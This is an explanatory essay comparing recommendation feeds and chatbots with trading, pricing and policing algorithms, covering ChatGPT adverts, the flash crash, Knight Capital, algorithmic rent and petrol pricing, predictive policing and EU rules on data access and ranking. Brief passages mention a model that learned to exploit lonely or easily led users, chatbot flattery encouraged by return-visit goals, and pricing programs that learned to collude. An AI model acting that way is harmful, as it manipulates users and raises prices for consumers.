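A recommendation feed has to infer what users want from their behaviour, but a chatbot can ask them, and they may explain their whole situation unprompted. This removes some of the guesswork and allows the chatbot to give frank, specific help. But the same details can reveal that a user is lonely or easily led, which is the kind of information that Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit.

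Most chatbots' weights change only when a new version is released, whereas the weights of a recommendation feed can change within minutes. A chatbot company therefore has time to test each version, but a mistake can still reach hundreds of millions of people within a day or two.

Both kinds of system have gaps in their data. If a chatbot tells the man that he was right to shout, the company learns how he rates that answer, but not how he would have rated advice to apologise. Companies can partly fill this gap by showing him two answers side by side. Even then, they learn only which answer he prefers at the time, and he may not find out for weeks whether it helped him get on with his neighbour.

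### Advertising and time spent

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI gave two main reasons for not trying to keep people in ChatGPT for as long as possible: less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and people who get real help will want to keep subscribing. The second reason is stronger for subscriptions than for advertising. A subscriber who asks one question a day pays as much as one who asks fifty and costs less to serve, but on a free account, fifty answers offer more places for adverts than one.

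In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans to test adverts in ChatGPT. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised that adverts would not influence the chatbot's answers and that it would not optimise for the time users spend in ChatGPT. By October ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Adverts appear below answers on the free and cheapest paid plans, but OpenAI doesn't show them to people it identifies as under 18.

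*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a separate language model that interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction for advertising space. The auction weighs an advert's relevance as well as the advertiser's bid, so a bicycle shop with a more relevant advert could beat a car dealer that bids more. Advertisers can aim for views, clicks or "conversions" such as purchases.

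In August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that ChatGPT chose adverts based on the current conversation, not on past chats or memories. OpenAI's more recent help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says the system also uses selected signals from a user's wider activity in ChatGPT if personalisation is on, and users can switch it off.

OpenAI has also been testing "Sponsored Agents", which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advert can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. OpenAI's promise that adverts won't affect answers is harder to apply here, because the conversation is part of the advertising. In an early update on its advert tests, OpenAI reported that the adverts had no effect on its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them, but these results predate the sponsored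 agents.

Evidence on whether OpenAI keeps its promise about time spent is indirect. In August 2025 the company added reminders to take a break during long sessions, although the sleep videos on the Chinese app suggest that such reminders don't always reduce use. Research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that people who used ChatGPT for long periods each day had worse outcomes, but this was a correlation, and people who were already struggling may have used it more.

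OpenAI openly tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In October 2025 it aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to The Decoder, an AI news site citing the New York Times. A company can pursue that goal without making sessions longer, for example by attracting new users or giving better answers. But Cheng and colleagues' participants were also more willing to return to a flattering chatbot, so aiming for return visits can encourage flattery even if the company ignores time spent.

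In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to boost ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted. OpenAI had used "user signals" to mean thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its first account of the GPT-4o episode. The phrase "better use" could mean correcting for users' fondness for flattery or giving their ratings more weight.

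## Automated trading, pricing and policing

Feeds and chatbots affect people by showing them words, pictures and videos. Other automated systems sell shares, set the price of petrol or direct police patrols. Comparing them with feeds helps to show what is peculiar to feeds and what is common to automated systems. For instance, the two best-documented trading failures involved programs that followed fixed rules, so a system can fail in this way without learning.

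### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They traced the crash to a mutual fund company selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

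The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. As Daly explains in *The Telltale Trade*, the program took no account of price or timing. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) describes the loop that followed:

1. The program sold contracts, and high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades within fractions of a second, bought many of them.
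2. About ten minutes later, these firms began selling to reduce their holdings.
3. Their trades raised the volume.
4. The fund company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

Suppose a program sells 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 200,000 a minute, the program sells 18,000, even if nobody new wants to buy.

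FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the official figures for a similar episode that afternoon. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., E-Mini futures fell by about 3%. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

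According to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011), the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened sharply at about 2:45, triggering an automatic five-second pause in trading of the contract on the futures exchange. The price began to recover soon afterwards.

Daly argues that the cause was one badly timed trade, not anything systemic. That trade did start the crash, but it can't explain what happened on its own, because the program's selling speed depended on how much everyone else was trading. The high-frequency traders had followed much the same pattern on the previous three days. Programs can therefore cause a crash together without any of them malfunctioning.

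The fund company's program placed orders without anyone approving each one. It used a fixed rule, as a thermostat does, to adjust its next order to the trading volume, which its own sales had helped to create. Both the company and the exchange could stop it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, lost control of its software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight installed new router code, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched on the old code.

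The old code originally counted completed trades and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't test the old code again, so on 1 August 2012 the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

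Unlike the fund company's program, the router failed to respond to the results of its own trades. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old code by name. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

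Staff could see a large position building up when trading began, but the monitoring program couldn't block orders. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held the unwanted shares, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that would enforce it. Engineers then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse.

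In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move too far. In June 2010, US exchanges began a pilot scheme that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. They later replaced the scheme with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price. Separate rules pause the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, pause it again at 13%, and close it for the day at 20%. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

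The circuit-breaker pilot was already running when Knight's router failed. But circuit breakers protect the market from sudden price moves, and a firm can lose heavily across 154 stocks without moving most of their prices very far. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule meant to fill this gap, which required brokers to have limits that block their own orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action of this kind.

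### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Some pricing software does learn. For *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated firms that competed on price, round after round, using Q-learning. Each firm's program kept a table with an entry for every combination of recent prices and possible next price. The entry estimated the profit that would follow, with later profit counting for less. After each round, the program updated the entry for the price it had just chosen:

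new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how much the program learns from one round, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. If α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95, an old estimate of 50, a profit of 4 and a best next estimate of 60 give a new estimate of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.95 × 60) = 51.1. The programs usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one at random.

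Because the update includes the next round, a program can learn how a price cut affects later profits. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a round at a high price, and one could earn 15 in a round by undercutting the other. If its rival never reacted, undercutting would pay. But if the rival cut its own price for the next two rounds, leaving each firm with 6 a round, the undercutter would earn 27 over three rounds instead of 30.

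The programs in the simulations learned strategies of this kind by trial and error. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. Prices typically ended up somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they didn't communicate. The effect weakened with three or four firms but remained substantial.

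The main weakness of this result is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change an hour, 300,000 rounds would take 34 years, and at one a minute they would take about seven months. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning can learn to collude only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's aims, and only if all competitors commit to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that learning is slow, but point out that prices start to rise long before the programs settle.

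### German petrol stations

The first large study of real pricing software, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), avoids the problem of simulated time by examining German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. In a summary of the research, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) report that, according to developers, the software trains on past prices, sales and costs, then sets a price and uses the resulting sales to set the next one. Developers also say that most customers let it run without human intervention. Because German law requires stations to disclose their prices, the software can also monitor every competitor.

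Stations don't announce adopting the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. They looked at how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations qualified.

Adopters might have differed from other stations in ways that also affected profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, since head offices often help pay for new technology. They estimate that adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. An earlier working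 paper by Assad estimated smaller increases of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Two further findings suggest that the software weakened competition instead of just helping stations to set prices more efficiently. Margins rose much more at stations with local competitors than at those without. Where every station in an area had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Matching price cuts quickly makes them less profitable, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software, and they know of no direct evidence of illegal conduct.

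Drivers would struggle to notice these increases in margins. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a 15% rise would add 1.2 cents and a 40% rise would add 3.2 cents. Prices can change by much more than that when the cost of oil moves.

### Software that recommends rents

In the United States, the main legal dispute concerns RealPage, whose software gives landlords daily recommendations on rent, according to Fortune (2025). Landlords can reject these recommendations, so the software's effect on tenants depends on how often landlords accept them. The US government alleged that RealPage used confidential data from competing landlords and that some features limited rent cuts. If it did use such data, the rents that landlords agree with tenants would feed into the rents the software recommends to their competitors, creating a feedback loop across many landlords.

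A settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 restricts this loop. RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents, and it can train on such data only once they are at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor, but it did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. Dixon reported on 19 May 2026 that a federal judge had approved the deal (*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

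In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements for renters who had sued RealPage and large landlords (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). North Carolina's own case was still active after RealPage's deal with the Justice Department, according to WSOC-TV. The state alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of all one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. A group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the Justice Department deal leaves them with nothing to sue over, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

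New York went further and banned landlords from setting rents using recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". A federal judge temporarily blocked that provision on 29 September 2026. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which the US constitution partly protects, and called the decision a "close call". RealPage is opposing New York's request to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

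These cases leave open the problem that Calvano and colleagues describe. The RealPage case concerns competitors who share data through one company, whereas the simulated firms shared nothing. Clark and Ershov point out that most competition laws target agreements between firms, so a firm that independently adopts a learning program would probably not break them, even if prices rose.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

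Predictive policing software uses crime records to suggest where police should patrol. PredPol, once the best-known product, treated crimes a little like earthquakes, in that each recorded incident temporarily raised the predicted risk of another in the same area. But police record more crime where they patrol, and those records influence where they go next.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this loop to two districts and one officer. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen with probability equal to its share of recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime there, it is added to that district's record. Suppose both districts have the same true crime rate, but district A starts with six recorded crimes and district B with four.

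| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a crime on each visit | 10% | 10% |
| Starting records | 6 | 4 |
| Average visits in 100 days | 60 | 40 |
| Average new records | 6 | 4 |
| Average records after 100 days | 12 | 8 |

District A still has 60% of the records after 100 days, and the new data seem to confirm that it has more crime. Any single run also depends on early luck. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of the officer's visits settles at a random value, with odds that depend on the starting records. When those records are six and four, A's share averages 60%, but it exceeds 75% in about one run in six and ends within five percentage points of the correct even split in only about one run in five.

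Even a slight difference in true crime rates makes the result more extreme. If the rate is 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second, although it has just 52% of the crime. Crimes that residents report enter the records wherever the officer is, which weakens the loop but doesn't eliminate it.

To correct this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of what the police find. The more often police visit a district, the smaller the proportion of its new records the software keeps. In the example, it would keep 40% of A's new records and 60% of B's. That leaves an average of 2.4 in each district, so the shares begin to move towards an even split. The method needs no access to the software's internal workings, since a police department can filter the data before entering it.

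Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on a version of PredPol, using crime records from Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use. The uncorrected predictions varied wildly between simulated runs, while the corrected ones still fluctuated, but around the correct ratio. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they record more of what they see in some neighbourhoods than in others, discarding records according to the number of visits may not be enough.

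The study shows that the loop can occur but does not measure how strongly it affected any real city. Residents of areas with many past records would be most exposed to it. In an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, PredPol directed police mainly to predominantly Black neighbourhoods, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019).

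In 2020 Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing. The Los Angeles police cited cost, so their decision is not evidence about the feedback loop. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. But in August 2025 the British government announced plans for a map that would predict where crime will occur in England and Wales. It wants the map in use by 2030.

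### Who bears the harm, and what stops it

| | Trading | Petrol and rents | Patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | The firm itself and other traders | Drivers and tenants | Residents of both districts |
| How soon does it show? | Within minutes | After months or years, often through research or a lawsuit | Perhaps never in the police's own records |
| Is there an automatic stop? | Yes, for prices and for each broker's orders | No equivalent of a circuit breaker | No equivalent of a circuit breaker |

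Automatic stops suit trading because everyone can see a price collapse immediately, and the firm at fault often loses money. Knight was losing money, so it had a strong reason to switch its router off. A petrol station has no financial reason to switch off pricing software that has raised its margin, and its customers don't know what the price would have been without the software. A police department might want to correct its software's mistakes but not notice them, because patrols keep recording crime where the software predicted it.

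Feeds are more like pricing and policing than trading, because the company usually gains from extra viewing and its data don't show what users would have done with a different feed. A circuit breaker for a feed would need a measure of harm that changes quickly enough to trigger it. Engagement wouldn't work, since it rose when the Chinese video app's sleep reminders kept people awake.

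## What companies and outside researchers can check

Oversight consists of seeing what a system does, judging it, and making it change, and an overseer may be able to do some of these without the others. Knight Capital's staff could see a huge position building up, but their monitoring program couldn't block the orders. The company behind a feed can see far more of what the feed does than outsiders can. Outsiders rely on what the company publishes, what users share, and what the law obliges the company to hand over.

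### How companies decide what to launch

An engineer who wants to change a feed usually runs an A/B test and takes the results to a launch review, where managers decide whether everyone gets the new version. Besides engagement, the managers look at protected metrics, such as crashes or abuse reports, which a new version must not make noticeably worse. A version that raised watch time by 0.5% and abuse reports by 3% might fail the review.

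Twitter's 2023 code release gave outsiders a rare look at such metrics. According to CSMaP, Twitter tracked how its system treated posts by Elon Musk and by prominent Democrats and Republicans, and fed the results into software it had historically used to evaluate launches. The code doesn't show how much these results influenced launch decisions. But if Twitter required equal treatment of the parties before a launch, that requirement could have blocked safety measures. Conservative accounts tended to share more misinformation, so a misinformation filter that applied one standard to everyone would have reduced their reach more. Twitter deleted this part of the code from the public release soon after people noticed it.

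Companies review launches one at a time, so small harms can add up. Suppose a company can reliably detect a 1% rise in abuse reports, and twenty launches each raise reports by 0.5%. Most would pass review, but together they would raise reports by more than 10%. To catch this, a company can keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version for months or years. Facebook used a holdout to compare feeds with and without penalties on low-quality posts over two years.

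A/B tests can also miss harm that one user does to another. Suppose a new version goes to 5% of users and provokes them into sending 1,000 extra abusive replies. If the targets are a random mix of users, about 950 of those replies go to people in the comparison group. The average person in each group then receives the same amount of extra abuse, so comparing abuse received would show no difference. The company would have to compare abuse sent instead.

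Companies don't measure some harms at all. OpenAI's launch tests for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, did not measure sycophancy. Companies also employ people to check things that metrics cover badly, such as whether labels are accurate and search results are relevant. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, argue that these people may not catch compound failures, in which several trivial faults build on one another. For example, someone might label a video about checking bicycle brakes as "stunts". The app shows it to fans of stunts, who swipe it away. The model then predicts that few people want it, so the app stops offering it to cyclists too. A reviewer who looked at only one step would see a plausible label, an ordinary swipe or a reasonable prediction.

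Kennedy and colleagues cite research on other kinds of algorithmic decisions in which human overseers decided correctly only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals first. Their short position paper includes no experiment on a recommender, so it gives a reason to doubt human oversight but doesn't estimate how often it fails. The GPT-4o update is a real case that fits their description, since each change had looked beneficial on its own.

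### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Most people in an A/B test don't know they are in one, and outsiders seldom review these tests. The best-known exception became public in 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had altered the feeds of 689,003 users. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, others saw fewer negative ones, and control groups had posts left out at random.

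People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The effects were tiny, and word counts are only rough evidence of mood.

Many people objected more to the lack of consent than to the result. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and the Cornell researchers had access only to the results. In a later expression of concern, the journal noted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the US rules on research with human participants, but that its methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining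 consent and letting people opt out.

The experiment was technically an ordinary A/B test, and Facebook would have faced even less scrutiny if it had kept the results to itself. In the 2020 election experiments, by contrast, Meta and its academic partners changed feeds only for people who had agreed to take part.

### What each outside method can answer

Researchers outside a company have several partial substitutes for its view.

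| Method | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | What steps and rules does the ranking use? | Why did this man see this post? |
| Test accounts | What does the app recommend after a given viewing history? | How do real people respond? |
| Browser extensions | What do volunteers see on a computer, and how do they respond if the order changes? | What happens in the phone app? |
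| Donated data | What have volunteers watched over months or years? | What would they have watched with a different ranking? |
| Public data from the platform | How widely did a public post spread? | Which users saw it, and why did the system choose it for them? |
| Internal data from the platform | What did the system recommend to whom, and what did the company's own tests find? | What happened to people in ways the company never recorded? |

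Donated data are records that users request from a company and pass on to researchers. Both donations and extensions depend on volunteers.

The methods work best in combination. Suppose a researcher suspects that an app recommends rants about cycle lanes to anyone who watches bicycle repair videos. Test accounts could show whether it does, because the researcher controls everything they watch. Donated histories could show how often this happens to real cyclists. An extension that hid the rants for a random half of volunteers could measure whether the rants made people angrier. None of these methods would show whether the company had seen the same pattern in its own tests and launched the system anyway.

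### What X's published code leaves out

Elon Musk wrote of X in February 2026, "We are open sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want," according to The Standard's *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*. Few companies publish software so central to their income, and the code has settled some questions. When people claimed in 2023 that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine, CSMaP's analysis found that the code in question applied to Spaces, an audio product, and not to ordinary tweets in the main feed. The code also showed that paying subscribers' ranking scores could double among people who didn't follow them and quadruple among people who did.

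But without the trained model, the code doesn't fully show how much each factor counts in the ranking. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that X's January 2026 release left out the training data, the final model and apparently the weights for different actions. X has since released a small trained model, but not the full one that ranks real feeds.

These omissions matter more than they did in 2023, because X has replaced most of its hand-written rules with learned predictions. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, argues that nobody at X now needs to write a political preference into the code, since the model can learn from users' reactions that anger keeps people on the platform. That is plausible, but researchers can't confirm or refute it from the code. They need evidence from real feeds, like those recorded in the experiment that switched X's algorithm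 on and off.

Publishing code also doesn't prove that the company's servers run it. CSMaP found that much of the 2023 code was missing but saw no sign that it was fake. An inspector with access to X's servers could get proof by comparing the running program with the published one. Or X could release the full model and let users download the data behind their own feeds, so they could recompute the order of the posts.

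Musk was responding to a Berlin court, which had ordered X to share data on the reach and engagement of posts about Hungary's election. The code couldn't have provided that data, because it describes how X scores posts and doesn't record who saw them.

### Public data under Article 40

Platforms used to give researchers more data voluntarily. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts how Twitter withdrew free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal route to data, but only from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, and only for research on "systemic risks" there, such as threats to elections, children or public health.

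Researchers apply to the platform itself for public data, which Article 40(12) covers. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) reports that TikTok's acceptance rate rose from 34% in late 2024 to 76% in early 2025, and YouTube's from 33% to 61%. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, found that X accepted 4.7% of requests. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) cites an independent tracker that suggests X is less restrictive than that, with about three quarters of applications rejected, but the tracker covers only researchers who choose to report their outcomes.

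The Berlin case began when X refused to give data to Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) gives the plaintiff's account. X argued that only individuals could count as researchers and that the group was an activist organisation. On 17 February 2026 an appeal court rejected both arguments and ordered X to provide the data until 30 June without quota limits. It also ruled that researchers can sue where they are based instead of in Ireland, where X is registered and lawsuits are expensive. Other German courts don't have to follow the decision. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue, which suggests that the right to data access is hard to use during an election campaign.

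Researchers who do get access may receive incomplete data. For *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026), the researchers used test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections to record everything that Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed sent to a device. They then looked for the same posts in Meta's and TikTok's research tools.

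Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. Some of the unavailable posts already had millions of views. TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends with a post. The missing information included many of the labels that show whether the company has moderated or demoted a post. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that this leaves researchers with data on how people use the platforms but little on how the platforms work.

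X agreed in July 2026 to process applications faster and to stop banning eligible researchers from scraping, which means collecting public posts with their own software. Bekavac and Palmieri consider the permission to scrape the most useful part of X's plan, because scraping was the only way they could find the gaps in the other companies' tools. X has not ruled out blocking scrapers by technical means.

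### Internal data under Article 40

A second route, Article 40(4), covers data that platforms don't publish. This can include personalised recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. Researchers have also asked for the results of companies' A/B tests, which would give them some of the evidence that companies use in launch reviews. A national regulator vets each application and requests the data on the researchers' behalf. Most of this work falls to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered.

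In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data on the day applications opened in late October 2025. They requested data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator, but its assessment turned out to be only advisory. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven criteria. It didn't accept their proof that they were university researchers because the documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority.

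Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves in part for applying before much guidance existed, and they accept that such sensitive data need strict safeguards. A better-prepared team would still face other obstacles. Applicants must show that they have funding, but funders often want to know first that the data will be available. Applicants must also specify data they have never seen. To study why an app showed people angry posts, a researcher might request the app's predictions about each user without knowing whether the company stores them. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but Klinger and colleagues find that only a few of these catalogues contain meaningful information.

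Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, Bruns (2026) noted at a conference in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Almost eleven months after the route opened, outsiders had therefore learned nothing new from it about how a recommender works. The route may eventually extend beyond feeds, since the EU now also treats ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

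### Independent audits

The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess their own systemic risks every year and to pay an outside auditor to check whether they comply. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) explains that the resulting documents don't establish whether users are safe. Still, auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, and its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running.

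An auditor can easily see whether a site checks ages, but judging a recommender requires a measure of harm and a baseline to compare it with. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, auditors of systemic risks have mostly kept to checking procedures. Such an audit might confirm that a company reviews every change to its ranking but not test how the changes affected users. They add that platforms, in their own reports, attribute risk to users' behaviour far more readily than to design. Companies also choose their auditors, and X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round of audits.

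Outsiders can't always read these assessments promptly. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised the Commission in February for refusing to consider releasing one of X's risk reports. The criticism came seventeen months after the complaint arrived.

X's new arrangements for researchers will test whether audits can do more. The European Commission has given the company six months from July to carry out its plan, followed by an external audit (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had found the audit measures insufficient. Bekavac and Palmieri propose that the auditor compare the data X gives researchers with the posts users receive, as they did for Instagram and TikTok.

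## What laws and courts require

Audits and data access help outsiders see what a recommender does, but they don't make a company change it. Laws can require companies to explain their ranking, offer a feed without profiling, reduce risks or protect minors, and courts can order them to pay for harm. The European Union's Digital Services Act has the broadest rules. The United States has no general federal law on ranking, so states have passed their own laws and sued companies.

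National regulators enforce the Digital Services Act against most platforms, and the European Commission supervises the largest ones. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025 according to Newsday, that would be about $12 billion. The Commission issued the first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of adverts and obstacles to researchers. The fine did not concern how X ranks content.

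### Explaining the ranking

Article 27 of the Act requires platforms to describe in plain language the "main parameters" of their recommenders and any options users have to change them, according to the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*. Platforms must also explain the relative importance of these parameters. But they don't have to list every parameter or reveal how they weight each one, according to the law firm Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*.

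An explanation can therefore be accurate without being very informative. In the earlier example of a bicycle photograph and a complaint about cyclists, where a like earns one point, the photograph comes first if a reply earns two points and the complaint comes first if a reply earns five. The explanation "Replies count for more than likes" would be true in both cases.

Both the Commission and national regulators can enforce Article 27 against the largest platforms. In an early result, the shopping site AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025 that covered the transparency of its recommendations, among many other things.

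China requires companies to explain their algorithms to the state as well as to users. Under rules in force since March 2022, a company whose recommender could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, within ten working days of launch and submit its own assessment of the algorithm. The regulator publishes only short descriptions, so officials learn much more than users do. The rules also require companies to promote "mainstream" values, which gives officials a way to influence what the algorithms recommend as well as to inspect them.

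### A feed without profiling

Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems* reproduces the full text). Profiling means using personal data automatically to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests. A feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological. An app could show the man from the bus stop the most-watched videos in his country, ranked by everyone's engagement instead of his own.

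Companies can comply with this rule and still make the option hard to use. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, filed a complaint alleging that YouTube's version is counter-intuitive and hard to find. EDRi also wants YouTube to stop nudging people back to the settings the company prefers.

The Dutch group Bits of Freedom took a similar complaint about Meta to court. In October 2025 an Amsterdam judge ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and to remember their choice. The apps had been returning to the personalised feed when people reopened them. Meta said it would appeal.

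China's 2022 rules also require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels an algorithm has given them. In September 2026, Australia's government proposed giving users a choice of feed.

Few people may use an option to switch personalisation off. In the survey that Lisa Harrison cited, only one in five people said they would. The rest may not be content with personalisation, though, because many people keep whatever setting they are given, as Meta found when it hid the number of likes by default.

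A law that made the unprofiled feed the default would affect many more people, but not always for the better, since chronological feeds showed people more untrustworthy content in the 2020 experiments. Lawmakers could instead require apps to ask each user which feed they want, with neither preselected.

Even an option that few people choose can help researchers. Gauthier and colleagues could test X's algorithm without the company's help because X already offered a chronological feed.

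### Assessing and reducing risks

Articles 34 and 35 go furthest because they can require a company to change the ranking itself. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the largest platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, taking into account the design of their recommenders, and then reduce those risks. Only the Commission can enforce these two articles.

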